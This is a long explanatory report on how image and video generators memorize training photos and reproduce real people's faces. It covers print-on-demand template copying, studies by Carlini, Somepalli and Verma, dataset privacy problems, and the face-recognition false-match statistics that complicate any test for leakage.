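Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different encoder that doesn't repeat the end marker. Kim and No attribute much of the drop in exact copies to this change, so Webster's comparison of the two versions can't show how much removing duplicates contributed. Kim and No did not study template copies. Webster still found 21 of these in Stable Diffusion 2, so the filler can't be their only cause.

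### Searching with ordinary shop phrases

Webster's prompts were captions from the training data, such as "Outshak Hand-Knotted Beige/Blue Area Rug by Shalom Brothers", which few people would type. Yarkoni and Livni wanted to know whether "area rug" would produce the same result.

The researchers built their prompts without using the training data. They asked ChatGPT which print-on-demand sites were likely to be in LAION-5B, the larger collection that includes LAION-2B, and looked up how those sites looked in March 2021, shortly before the last web crawl that went into the collection. From the sites' product menus they took about 108 phrases, such as "athletic shoes" and "unisex t-shirts", and put one of six descriptions in front of each: "Galaxy", "Floral", "Abstract Art", "I Heart ML", "blue" or "red". They then generated 25 to 50 images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, all on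 a single graphics card.

Next, the researchers looked for repeats. They knew which product each prompt had requested, so they could use existing software to find and mask it in the picture. They then used CLIP, which can also turn images into lists of numbers, to compare what remained, and grouped pictures whose similarity exceeded 0.95. Even two matching pictures were enough to raise suspicion. They inspected the groups by eye and searched for the original photo with Google Lens and on the shops' pages. They recognized copies that appeared only once because they had already seen the shop photo.

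Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in all. The prompt didn't have to resemble the original caption closely. For example, "Galaxy Print Universal Fit Car Seat Covers" returned a picture whose caption mentioned "Wild Hearts" and "Horse Lovers" and shared little with the prompt except the car seat covers.

Phrases and templates don't match one to one. "Throw Pillow", "Decorative Cushion" and "Pillow Sham" can all produce the same picture, and one phrase can produce several. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports a similar pattern for prompts taken from the training data, where 20 pictures from one prompt could match as many as 17 different training images. A service would therefore gain little by blocking the exact prompts that researchers publish.

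To check their own judgment, the researchers showed 70 volunteers a shop photo next to two pictures generated from the same prompt and asked which of the two, if either, contained copied elements. The test used 56 shop photos, and the answers supported the researchers' labels. However, the volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks, and they were asked about copying in general, not whether they would recognize the person.

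### The people in the photos

Most of the products on the list are household goods, and a template for a rug or a pillow usually shows part of a room. People appear mainly in the templates for clothes. Yarkoni and Livni show three generated people next to the source photos, which came from the shops Redbubble and Zazzle. The prompts were "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt", "Abstract Art Graphic T-Shirt Dress" and "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt". The researchers don't say how many of the 67 templates contain a person, so that total doesn't indicate how many people the model can reproduce.

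The person in the first picture could be identified because C. Wolf had written about them in GQ in 2018. The article's title, *The Accidental Model of the Alt-Right*, refers to a hazard of print-on-demand that is older than image generators. Once someone has posed in a blank shirt, the shop's software can put any customer's slogan on it, including a far-right one, and a shopper may take the wearer for a supporter. Stable Diffusion can show the same person to a user who has never visited the shop and only asked for abstract art.

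People who pose for such photos also lose out as workers. Yarkoni and Livni point out that these people earned money from exactly this kind of picture, which the generator now supplies without them.

The evidence that these are copies is fairly strong. The generated picture shares the person, pose and setting with a particular shop photo, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a similar face alone. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often distorts faces, but the haircut and pose can still match the source.

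### Blends and wandering backgrounds

The prompt "Essential T-Shirt" produced the picture that combined one person's tattoo with another's hair. Yarkoni and Livni found other pictures that combined two or sometimes three sources. They suspect that many more combine smaller pieces of more sources, in which case nobody could tell where the result came from.

Blends are hard to catch with a detector that compares whole pictures, because each source makes up only a small part of the blend. Template copies are also hard to catch, even when they have a single source, because the detector also compares the new print with the old one, and the two differ. *Demystifying* found that a widely used detector could miss near-identical pictures that differ in a small area.

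Yarkoni and Livni also saw small substitutions, such as a different lamp or chair in an otherwise identical room. They think the first denoising step may set the layout, so that later steps can change only details.

Sometimes a template appeared with a different product. The prompt "Abstract Art Tank Top" produced a tank top in a setting the researchers knew from T-shirt photos. They traced the T-shirt version to a shop but found no source for the tank top. If the model transferred the setting on its own, a person who posed only for T-shirts could appear in clothes they never modeled. But shops reuse photos across products, and the researchers found one background used for both a wall tapestry and a canvas print, so the tank top photo may have existed somewhere they didn't look.

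### Fifty-four pictures of a mug

To test the cause directly, Yarkoni and Livni made a small print-on-demand catalog. They photographed a coffee mug beside an iPhone in three places in their lab and pasted 18 simple patterns onto each photo, for a total of 54 images. They then trained Stable Diffusion further on these images.

The model reproduced the three photos as templates. It also blended them and varied their details, as it had with the shop photos. In a second round, the researchers used three professional product photos and more realistic printing. The model no longer reproduced whole templates, but it still produced blends and recognizable objects.

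They also asked the retrained model for tea cups, which were not in the new photos. The backgrounds resembled those of the mug pictures, in some cases only in color and texture. The cups had new shapes and appeared from above, an angle none of the mug photos used. This is good evidence that a setting can spread to a related product without any matching photo, so the tank top picture may well have been a real case of this.

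The experiment is less informative about the original cause. It shows that repeating one photo and one phrase while changing the print can produce template copying. But a model trained on only 54 images may copy whatever they contain, and the researchers describe no comparison with 54 unrelated photos. The result also can't show how many times a photo must be repeated among billions of others before a model copies it. The second round, which was closer to what shops do, gave the weaker result. The experiment also used a mug, which is much simpler than a face.

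### How often would a user run into this?

The 43 successful phrases are 40% of those tried, but each had roughly a hundred chances or more to produce a template. Yarkoni and Livni give no rate per picture, but their test of a countermeasure by Chen and colleagues allows a partial estimate. They generated three pictures for each of the 43 successful phrases. Before the countermeasure, 28 phrases produced at least one copy, so at least 28 of the 129 pictures, or 22%, were copies. Copying was common for these phrases, at least, though most of the copies presumably showed things and not people.

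The countermeasure varies the wording of the prompt, which helps little when many different wordings lead to the same photo. It lowered the number of phrases from 28 to 22, and some of the altered prompts no longer produced the requested item. The matching detector checks whether the network's attention is concentrated on the end of the text, which is a sign of copying. It detected 72% of the template copies, but only 52% of the pictures it flagged were copies.

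The researchers also checked whether people type such phrases. In a collection of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts, 12,706 contained one of the phrases that had produced templates, or about one in 560. In a collection of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, 818 did, or about one in 2,200. The researchers reran 35 of the shortest prompts, and 15 produced a template. One was "Walter White Wall Mural", apparently from a fan of the television series *Breaking Bad*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 returned a picture that matched a shop's photo of a mural with oranges.

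Fifteen out of 35 is a high share, but these prompts were short. Longer prompts leave less for the model to fill in, so their share would probably be lower. The original pictures were no longer available from Midjourney, and the Stable Diffusion collection was too large to search, so nobody knows how many of those users received a copied photo, let alone a copied person.

### Newer models

Yarkoni and Livni found clear template copies in two other models from around the time of Stable Diffusion 1.4. DeepFloyd's pictures had too little contrast for automatic grouping, so they checked them by eye and found templates that Stable Diffusion had not produced. They could try only a limited set of prompts on Midjourney v4, but these returned both templates and blends.

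The results were weaker for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, all from 2024, but each still produced some recognizable copies. On Midjourney v6.1, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" produced a picture close to the shop photo, though no longer an almost exact copy. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced a distorted version of a known beach towel template, including a person in the same pose. The researchers had prompted it with a long Amazon product description that included the brand name and the towel's diameter, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary prompts.

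Yarkoni and Livni suggest that changes in how Stable Diffusion 3.5 learned to connect text with images may have made it more resistant. The test may also have made the newer models look better than they are, because it used phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose shop photos date from 2021 or earlier. A model trained on more recent data could have memorized other photos under other phrases, as DeepFloyd evidently had, and this test would miss them.

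Researchers keep studying Stable Diffusion 1.4 partly because it has a published list of prompts known to cause copying. According to *Demystifying*, no such list exists for newer models, and Kim and No write that nobody has yet examined Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux systematically for memorization. The shop-phrase method doesn't need a list or the training data, so a developer could run it on a current model. Yarkoni and Livni did not try it on any image generator that OpenAI or Google released in 2025 or 2026.

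## Why does a model learn some people's faces and not others'?

LAION-2B-en, the English-language image collection behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, contains roughly 362,000 pictures of Donald Trump and three of the jazz singer Samara Joy. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) counted the pictures of 400 celebrities in the collection and had Stable Diffusion draw each of them by name. The results for people with very few pictures didn't look like them, and the likeness generally improved as the count rose. But Stable Diffusion still drew poor likenesses of some people with about a thousand pictures. A model can also reproduce a single photo almost exactly if the collection holds enough copies of it.

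### Many copies of one photo

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, 2023) searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for copied training photos. They expected the model to be most likely to copy repeated images, so they looked for near-duplicates among its 160 million training images and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated. They then generated 500 pictures per caption, 175 million in all.

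Carlini and colleagues suspected a memorized photo if at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. To compare two pictures, they cut each into 16 tiles and measured the difference between the worst-matching pair of tiles. Comparing whole pictures had produced too many false alarms, for example when two pictures shared only a gray background.

They then checked the suspects against the real training images, using the distance

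√( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching values in the two images and d is the number of values. They found 94 pictures within 0.15 of a training image, and 13 more near-copies by eye. That makes 107, or about one for every 3,300 captions.

One of the copied pictures was Ann Graham Lotz's Wikipedia profile photo, which had the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". Given only her name, the model generated a picture at a distance of 0.031 from the original. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. A recognizable person was the main subject in 58% of the copied pictures, while 17% showed products for sale.

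Most of the copied photos had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Carlini and colleagues had deliberately tested heavily duplicated images, so this result doesn't prove that rarer photos are safe. They therefore also tested photos that were unlike the rest of the collection. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced three of 500, none of which had a duplicate in its training data.

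Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. This rate isn't directly comparable to Stable Diffusion's one in 3,300, because the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list, to images with fewer copies. The test on unusual photos is a better comparison, and Imagen copied more there too. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is because Imagen was larger and trained for longer on a smaller dataset. For a private person, repeated copies of a photo greatly raise the risk, but having only one photo online doesn't guarantee that a model won't reproduce it.

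This search counted only near-copies. When Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was clearly him, yet even the closest training image was more than 0.3 away from it. The model had learned his face from many different photos.

### Captions that work like keys

An early study of copying in Stable Diffusion, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), took its prompts from training captions, which makes copying more likely. Between 0.5% and 2% of the generated pictures contained an object that was at least partly copied. To estimate copying in ordinary use, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 for *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023). They compared the results with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the total, and about 1.2% of the pictures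 scored above 0.5 on a copy-detection measure.

Somepalli and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because their search covered only part of the data and could miss matches. But some of the 1,200 were false alarms caused by simple textures, and the figure covers all kinds of pictures, not just those of people. One match came from a prompt that did ask for a real person, the actor Jake Gyllenhaal. Another prompt, for a flower made of fire, produced something close to a print of orchids whose caption had almost nothing in common with the prompt.

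The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had already removed many duplicates from its training data, so repetition couldn't be the whole explanation. Somepalli and colleagues studied about 50 images that each had at least 250 copies in LAION, and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a sample of each image's captions. The model closely reproduced an image only when its captions were also similar to one another.

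Somepalli and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on a small photo collection, using different kinds of captions. The model copied least when every photo had the caption "An image" and most when each photo had its own accurate description. When each photo had a unique string of random words instead, the amount of copying fell in between. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one item from the model's memory.

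Giving each photo several captions weakened the link between the photo and any one caption. The test used the similarity score that the closest 5% of generated pictures reached or exceeded. When images were repeated with the same captions, this score was 0.663. With 20 extra captions per image, it fell to 0.470. Varied captions also lowered the score when the collection had no added duplicates, from 0.638 to 0.420.

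A person's full name is unusually good at linking a prompt to particular photos, because few other photos share it. "T-shirt" is normally poor at this, and can work only if a large share of the photos captioned with it look alike, as in the shop listings that cause template memorization. Somepalli and colleagues also found that models copy visually simple images more often than complex ones, with correlations of about −0.3 between complexity and copying. A studio portrait against a plain wall is presumably easier to memorize than a face in a crowd.

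These experiments are now three years old, but *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) still treats captions as comparable in importance to duplication. Evidence on newer models is thinner. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, Yarkoni and colleagues found traces of known shop photos even where they could no longer reconstruct the photos. They warn that a model may still have memorized something when reconstruction fails.

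Video models also copy their training data. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how researchers extracted training material from several models using 500 prompts that tend to trigger copying. They measured copied content separately from copied motion, which is useful here because a model can reproduce the way someone walks without reproducing their face. Because they chose prompts likely to trigger copying, the results can't show how often an ordinary request produces a video of a real person.

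### How many photos does it take?

To find out exactly how many pictures of someone a model needs, a researcher would have to retrain it repeatedly with different numbers of pictures, which would cost millions of dollars. Verma and colleagues instead used a model that was already trained and compared people who appeared in different numbers of its training pictures. If the model can draw people who appear in 500 training pictures but not people who appear in 200, the threshold probably lies between the two.

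The researchers first searched the training captions for each person's name. Only about 60% of the pictures they found showed the person, so they used a face recognition network to remove the rest. Next they generated 1,000 pictures of each person from five simple prompts, such as "Close-up headshot of" followed by the name. They scored each person by the average similarity between the generated faces and the ten closest training photos. They then sorted the people by number of training pictures and used a standard statistical method to find the first point where the scores clearly jumped. They call the number of pictures at that point the imitation threshold.

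| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model (LAION-400M) | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 |

The estimates for faces therefore run from 284 to 626 pictures, but they are rough. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, Verma and colleagues give ranges of 399 ± 85 for celebrities and 284 ± 87 for politicians. An earlier version of the study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), got a range of 234 to 527 by comparing generated faces with all of a person's training photos instead of the ten closest. The counts also appear to include repeated copies, so 400 pictures may mean fewer than 400 different photos.

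To see whether the threshold matched human judgment, the researchers asked 15 people to rate the likeness in generated pictures of 40 celebrities. The picture-count threshold correctly predicted whether people would see a likeness for 33 of the celebrities (82.5%).

### Are people with different photo counts comparable?

The method works only if people with different numbers of photos are otherwise alike. If celebrities with 200 photos tend to have worse photos than celebrities with 500, an effect of photo quality will look like an effect of the number of photos.

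Verma and colleagues tested this by comparing people whose counts differed by less than ten. The average difference in score was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. These averages are weaker support than they seem, because positive and negative differences cancel out. If one pair differs by +0.3 and another by −0.3, the average is zero even though the scores within each pair are far apart. The researchers also plotted the individual differences and judged them small. But about 50 of the 400 celebrities had ten pictures or fewer, so many of the pairs must consist of two people with very few pictures, who would both score near zero however different their photos were.

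In a second, more direct test, they chose ten politicians who had become well known only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including Javier Milei and Vivek Ramaswamy, and trained the model further on photos of each one. The average score was 0.07 with 50 photos, 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200 and 0.26 with 250. In the original model, politicians above the threshold averaged 0.26, so the researchers concluded that the new politicians needed about 250 photos. This was close to the 234 they had estimated for that model from the existing politicians.

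The match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck. The researchers mixed each politician's photos with other images for a total of 10,000, so 250 photos made up 2.5% of the training material. In LAION-2B-en, 250 photos are about one in every nine million images. The scores also rose gradually, with no jump at 250. With 100 photos the model was more than halfway to the target score, so it may still produce a partial likeness of someone with fewer photos than the threshold.

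The researchers' exceptions show that a model can learn one person's face much better than another's even when the collection has the same number of pictures of each. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures in the collection, which is above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her poorly. When several people share a photo, the model can't easily learn which face belongs to the name. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo photos as celebrities, which may be why the threshold for politicians is lower.

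Some people seemed to be exceptions in the other direction, with few pictures but recognizable results, because their pictures were undercounted. Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model drew her fairly well. The collection had another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie Newton". Verma and colleagues found that most of the celebrities who were recognizable despite a low count also go by other names. A developer who relied on name counts to decide whom the model could draw would have missed Newton.

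A few hundred pictures is a reasonable rough estimate of how many these models need to learn a face, when the prompt contains the person's name. It isn't a safe limit, and it may not apply to larger models or newer training data. It also doesn't cover a shop photo that appears thousands of times without naming the person in it.

Pictures whose captions omit the person's name matter especially for generic prompts. Verma and colleagues checked 100,000 random LAION pictures for ten celebrities. They found 52 matches for Abraham Lincoln, only one of which had his name in the caption. Captions named Kate Middleton in one of her 34 matches and Trump in none of his 16. They treat the unnamed pictures as negligible because even Lincoln's 51 were only 0.051% of the sample. But if the sample is typical, the full collection has more than a million unnamed pictures of Lincoln and only about 71,000 named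 ones.

Some of these may be false matches, and some captions may have used only a surname. But if a caption describes a photo of a president in ordinary words without naming him, the model learns to connect those words with his face.

### From "president" to one man

Suppose a collection contains 100 photos with "president" in the caption. Sixty show one man, and the other 40 show four other presidents, ten photos each. If a model reproduced these proportions, the man would appear in 60% of the pictures it made for "president". The chance that he appeared in all four pictures of a set would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

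Guidance can make him much more common. In theory, guidance of strength w gives each face a weight of

P(face | text)^(1 + w) / P(face)^w

where P(face | text) is the face's share of the photos with that text, and P(face) is its share of the whole collection. Real generators follow this formula only roughly. If the five presidents are equally common in the collection as a whole, the lower part is the same for all of them and can be ignored. With w = 1, the man's weight is 0.6² = 0.36, and the others have 0.1² = 0.01 each, or 0.04 together. He now appears in 0.36 / 0.40 = 90% of the pictures. With w = 3, he appears in 99.7%, and four pictures out of four would almost always show him.

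This might be why Midjourney gave Engadget four Trumps out of four, although the company's training data isn't public.

Fame alone doesn't have this effect. If the man is also six times as common as each of the other presidents in the whole collection, the lower part of the formula cancels the boost and he stays at 60%. Guidance favors a face that appears more often with the words in the prompt than in the collection as a whole. A catalog model who is rare in the collection but always appears with the words "Unisex T-Shirt" fits this description well.

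*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes reversing guidance for memorized prompts by giving a negative weight to the estimate made with the text. The method builds on earlier findings that certain "trigger" words in a prompt can cause the copying. Pushing the image away from the prompt too strongly can ruin it, so a second term pulls it back toward a coherent picture.

A model can also keep generating the same version of a person. In examples from Verma and colleagues, the training photos show Samuel L. Jackson at different ages, with different hair and beards, but the generated pictures show him only as a bald, middle-aged man with little or no beard.

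### Faster models, less variety

Many developers speed up their models by distillation, training a second model to produce in a few steps what the original produces in many. The faster model often produces less varied pictures. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared 100 pictures made from the same prompt and found that distilled models returned visibly similar ones from different random starts.

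*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) shows the same problem in video. The researchers compared Wan2.1, a video model that takes 50 steps, with a distilled version that takes four. They made eight videos per prompt and scored their variety, with higher scores meaning more variety. The score fell from 0.113 to 0.082 for a boy lighting sparklers in his backyard, and from 0.122 to 0.058 for a barista pouring latte art. Their fix raised the scores to 0.132 and 0.245, both above the original model's. These are selected examples, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

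Both studies measure the variety of whole pictures, including the layout and background, so they don't directly show that faces recur more often. If faces become less varied, the effect on identity leakage depends on which face the model draws most often. In the example with the presidents, a distilled model might draw the most common man nearly every time, or it might draw an invented gray-haired statesman, which would leak nobody's identity.

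### When unrelated prompts lead to the same picture

The "president" example depends on a word the model has learned well. Prompts it hasn't learned to interpret can also produce similar pictures, as Simonen and colleagues found with Midjourney's default images. They collected 189,432 short prompts that people used between July 2022 and March 2025, each with four pictures, and used software to group pictures that looked alike. They then discarded any group whose prompts shared a word or had related meanings.

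This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, or 4.84% of the dataset by their count. They warn that this isn't a rate for Midjourney as a whole, because they included only prompts of up to 25 characters. Longer prompts usually contain something the model recognizes and draws instead.

Recurring subjects included floating islands, endless staircases and "depictions of seemingly the same person". The researchers judged by appearance and did not compare the faces with photos of real people, so the study is evidence that unrelated prompts can converge on one face, but not that the face belongs to a real person rather than one the model invented.

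The study also provides little evidence about role words. Simonen and colleagues removed groups of related prompts, so they would have thrown out identical men generated for "president", "the president" and "US president". Their smaller manual experiment used the same random start for every prompt, and a different start often gave a different default image. In normal use, where the starts vary, a particular face would probably recur less often than the manual results suggest.

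### How private people get into the data

People can end up in a training set without putting their own photos online. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this usually happens. A friend, employer or photographer uploads a picture to a website. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, records the page. A dataset developer extracts the picture's web address and the text attached to it, and model developers use the resulting list to download the picture.

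Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from web archives from 2014 to 2022. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. The collection's developers used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Anyone who downloads the collection can also turn the blurring off.

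*DataComp* (2023) acknowledges that face detection can miss people and that distinctive clothing may identify a celebrity or athlete whose face is blurred. It also reports that blurring made little difference to the performance of models trained on the collection, but those models match images with text. Blurring could do more harm to a model that has to draw faces.

It is unclear whether any popular commercial image generator used CommonPool, but LAION-5B was a source of training data for Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. The two datasets come from the same web archives and overlap substantially. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION only supplied links.

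People can ask to be removed from some of these collections, if they know they are in them. Website owners can opt out of crawling, and many began to block AI crawlers in 2023, but that didn't affect a collection made from archives that end in 2022.

The number of private people's faces in a dataset is a poor guide to how many of them a model can reproduce. A private person with three holiday photos online is far below any of the estimated thresholds, and Stable Diffusion failed to reproduce even the unusual photos that Carlini and colleagues tried, which appeared only once in its training data. The private people at most risk are probably those whose photo many websites reuse, such as catalog and stock photo models.

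### What removing duplicates can and can't do

Before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI noticed that earlier internal models sometimes reproduced training images exactly. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 prompts from its training data and sorted them by similarity to the matching training images. It traced the copying to images that appeared many times in the dataset, so it removed the duplicates and kept only one copy of each image.

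Later results are mixed. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 almost never copied the heavily duplicated images that had caused trouble in version 1.4. But 1.2% of the pictures the same model generated from real users' prompts were likely copies. Removing duplicates may not account for all of the improvement, since Kim and No attribute much of it to the new text encoder. Carlini and colleagues tested small models and concluded that removing duplicates didn't offer an acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness.

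Somepalli and colleagues also recommend rewriting the captions of near-duplicates so that no single phrase retrieves the image. This could make some faces more likely to appear in response to generic prompts, though they did not test for that. If a captioning model replaces a singer's name with "a woman singing on a stage", her name becomes less likely to produce her face, but her face is now paired with the kind of words people use in generic prompts. The effect would probably be small if thousands of other singers had similar captions, but it might not be if only a few did.

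Removing duplicates also doesn't remove different photos of the same person. In the "president" example, if all 100 photos are different, the man's share stays at 60%. If 45 of his 60 photos are copies of his official portrait and all the other photos are different, removing the 44 extra copies leaves 16 photos of him among 56, so his share falls to 29%.

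## How can a leak be told apart from a chance resemblance?

To show that a model learned a real person's face in training, a researcher has to find more matches between generated and real faces, or closer ones, than chance would produce. A resemblance alone isn't enough, because any invented face will look like somebody.

### How many strangers match an invented face?

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that a face recognition system wrongly counts as a match. The US standards agency NIST, which tests such systems, estimates it by comparing many pairs of photos of different people and counting the scores at or above the match threshold, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). When a system compares one face with everyone in a gallery, the expected number of false matches is roughly

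gallery size × false match rate

With a gallery of ten million people and a false match rate of one in a million, each invented face matches ten strangers on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a face matches nobody is about 1 in 22,000. That false match rate is strict but realistic, and Grother, a NIST researcher, uses it to track how one company's algorithms have improved. UK police search an even larger gallery of more than 19 million custody photos, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

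A small gallery doesn't solve the problem if the threshold is looser. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 invented faces with 1,000 celebrities at a false match rate of one in ten thousand. Those million comparisons would produce about 100 false matches, spread over roughly 95 of the invented faces. The researcher could report that almost a tenth of the pictures showed a celebrity, even though the model hadn't leaked anyone.

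The formula is approximate. NIST points out that some search algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery, so their false alarms don't grow in proportion to its size. NIST also measures the rate on pairs of people of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity, who are harder to tell apart than people paired at random. A rate measured on real photos may not hold for generated faces.

A researcher can raise the threshold to get fewer false matches, but will then miss more real ones. Generated likenesses are especially easy to miss, because even fairly faithful ones can get low scores, as Casey Wilson's did.

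### The rate isn't the same for everyone

At a fixed threshold, one algorithm that NIST tested wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. If the gallery held 1,000 people from the same group, an invented young Polish man would have 0.06 false matches on average, and an invented older Nigerian woman would have 14. A researcher who counted matches without correcting for this difference might conclude that the generator leaks older Nigerian women far more often, even if it leaks neither group.

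NIST has found more false matches for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young, though with exceptions. *FRTE Demographics* explains that this happens even with excellent photos, and that one possible cause is too few photos of a group in the recognition network's own training data. Poor photos mainly cause the opposite error, in which the system fails to match two photos of the same person.

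The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) found similar differences in software that UK police use. The test used a gallery of about 180,000 photos, divided evenly among Asian, Black and white people and between men and women. Researchers searched for people who were not in the gallery, so every match was false. At the looser of two thresholds, 0.04% of searches for white people returned a match, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

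At the stricter threshold there were no false matches, but when the right person was in the gallery, the software found them in only 91.9% of searches, down from 99.9% without a threshold. The software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences between groups remained with newer algorithms in NIST's results of September 2026.

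NIST recommends basing the match threshold on the group with the most false matches. In a leakage test, that would make leaks harder to detect in every other group. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the generated faces in each group with real strangers from the same group.

### Early comparisons with training photos

Most research on this question uses generators that make only faces and take no text prompt. *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, 2021), an early study, used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real photos, and each improves by training against the other. StyleGAN2 had learned from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photos that Tinsley and colleagues treated as each showing a different person.

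Researchers reasoned that if a generator leaked identities, its faces should be closer to training faces than training faces are to one another. To test this, they used five face recognition systems to measure the distance between the two faces in each of 28,547 random pairs of training photos and 57,094 pairs of one training photo and one generated face.

This pattern appeared with two systems, ArcFace and SphereFace. With two others, the generated faces were slightly farther away, and with the fifth there was no significant difference. Accuracy doesn't explain the disagreement, because the fifth system had been the most accurate in a preliminary test and SphereFace the second least accurate.

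Tinsley and colleagues also calculated that, at an ArcFace threshold that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of real people, a generated face would match a training face 6.6 times as often. They interpreted this as an extra risk for people whose photos are in the training data. However, all the real people in the comparison were in the training data, so the experiment can't show that anyone else would be safer. The generator's settings could also explain the result. The researchers used a setting that trades variety for quality by keeping faces nearer to the average, and an average-looking face may be closer to everyone's, including those of people who aren't in the training data.

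In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) looked for the closest matches instead of comparing random pairs. They studied six synthetic face datasets, which researchers create to train face recognition systems without photos of real people. They compared every synthetic face with every photo in the generator's training data and inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs from each dataset by eye. For one dataset made with two generators, they compared the faces only with the first generator's training data.

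In all six datasets, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found synthetic faces that several observers unanimously judged to show a person from the training data. Some were slightly altered copies of a photo, while others showed the same person in a different pose or light. DCFace's creators had already removed faces that were too similar to training photos, but that dataset's 100 closest pairs still included leaks.

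They also found that almost every synthetic face had a match in the training data, at a threshold with a false match rate of one in 10,000. Chance could account for this. Three of the datasets came from generators trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has about 494,000 photos, so each face would have about 49 false matches on average. They compared the other three with FFHQ's 70,000 photos, which would give about seven false matches per face.

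Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did not treat the number of matches as a count of leaks. Some of the highest-scoring pairs showed young children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart. Others showed people who looked clearly different, and some of the synthetic pictures contained no face at all. The near-copies are good evidence of leakage, but the pairs that share only a similar face are weaker evidence because the researchers didn't check how many equally convincing pairs they would find among photos the generator wasn't trained on.

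### Measuring similarity against the real population

In October 2026, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues made that kind of check in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*. They compared nine synthetic face datasets with four collections of real photos, including some that had not been used to make the synthetic faces. They used five face recognition networks, both separately and with their scores averaged.

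Borsukiewicz and colleagues first counted matches at a false match rate of one in 1,000. At least 99.9% of the faces in every synthetic dataset had a match in CASIA-WebFace and in WebFace4M, which has 4.2 million photos, whether or not the generator had used those photos. They call this "phantom leakage". It is expected from the gallery-size formula, which gives each face about 494 false matches in CASIA-WebFace and 4,200 in WebFace4M.

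Some of the supposedly unseen people may have been in the generator's training data. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) suggests that collections of real faces probably overlap. That could explain some of the matches, but chance alone can explain nearly all of them.

The choice of recognition network also strongly affected the results. One network matched 0.4% of the faces in CemiFace, a synthetic dataset with no known connection to the CelebA photos, to a CelebA face, while another matched 99.1%.

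Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called Scaled Overlap. For each synthetic face, they find the most similar real face and record the score. For each real face, they find the most similar face of a different real person and record that score too. Then they calculate

SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

where f_S(x) describes how often the synthetic faces get a score of x, and F_R(x) is the share of real faces with a score up to x. The result is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic face has a closer match than a randomly chosen real face does. A value of 50 means that synthetic faces are about as close to real people as real people are to each other, and a higher value suggests leakage.

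For example, suppose four real faces have closest-match scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and two synthetic faces have scores of 0.45 and 0.65. The first synthetic score is higher than two of the real scores, and the second is higher than all four. The synthetic score is therefore higher in six of the eight comparisons, which gives an SO of 75.

The synthetic datasets contain many pictures of each invented person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues calculated SO once for single images and once for identities, using the average embedding of all the pictures of a person. These are some of their results:

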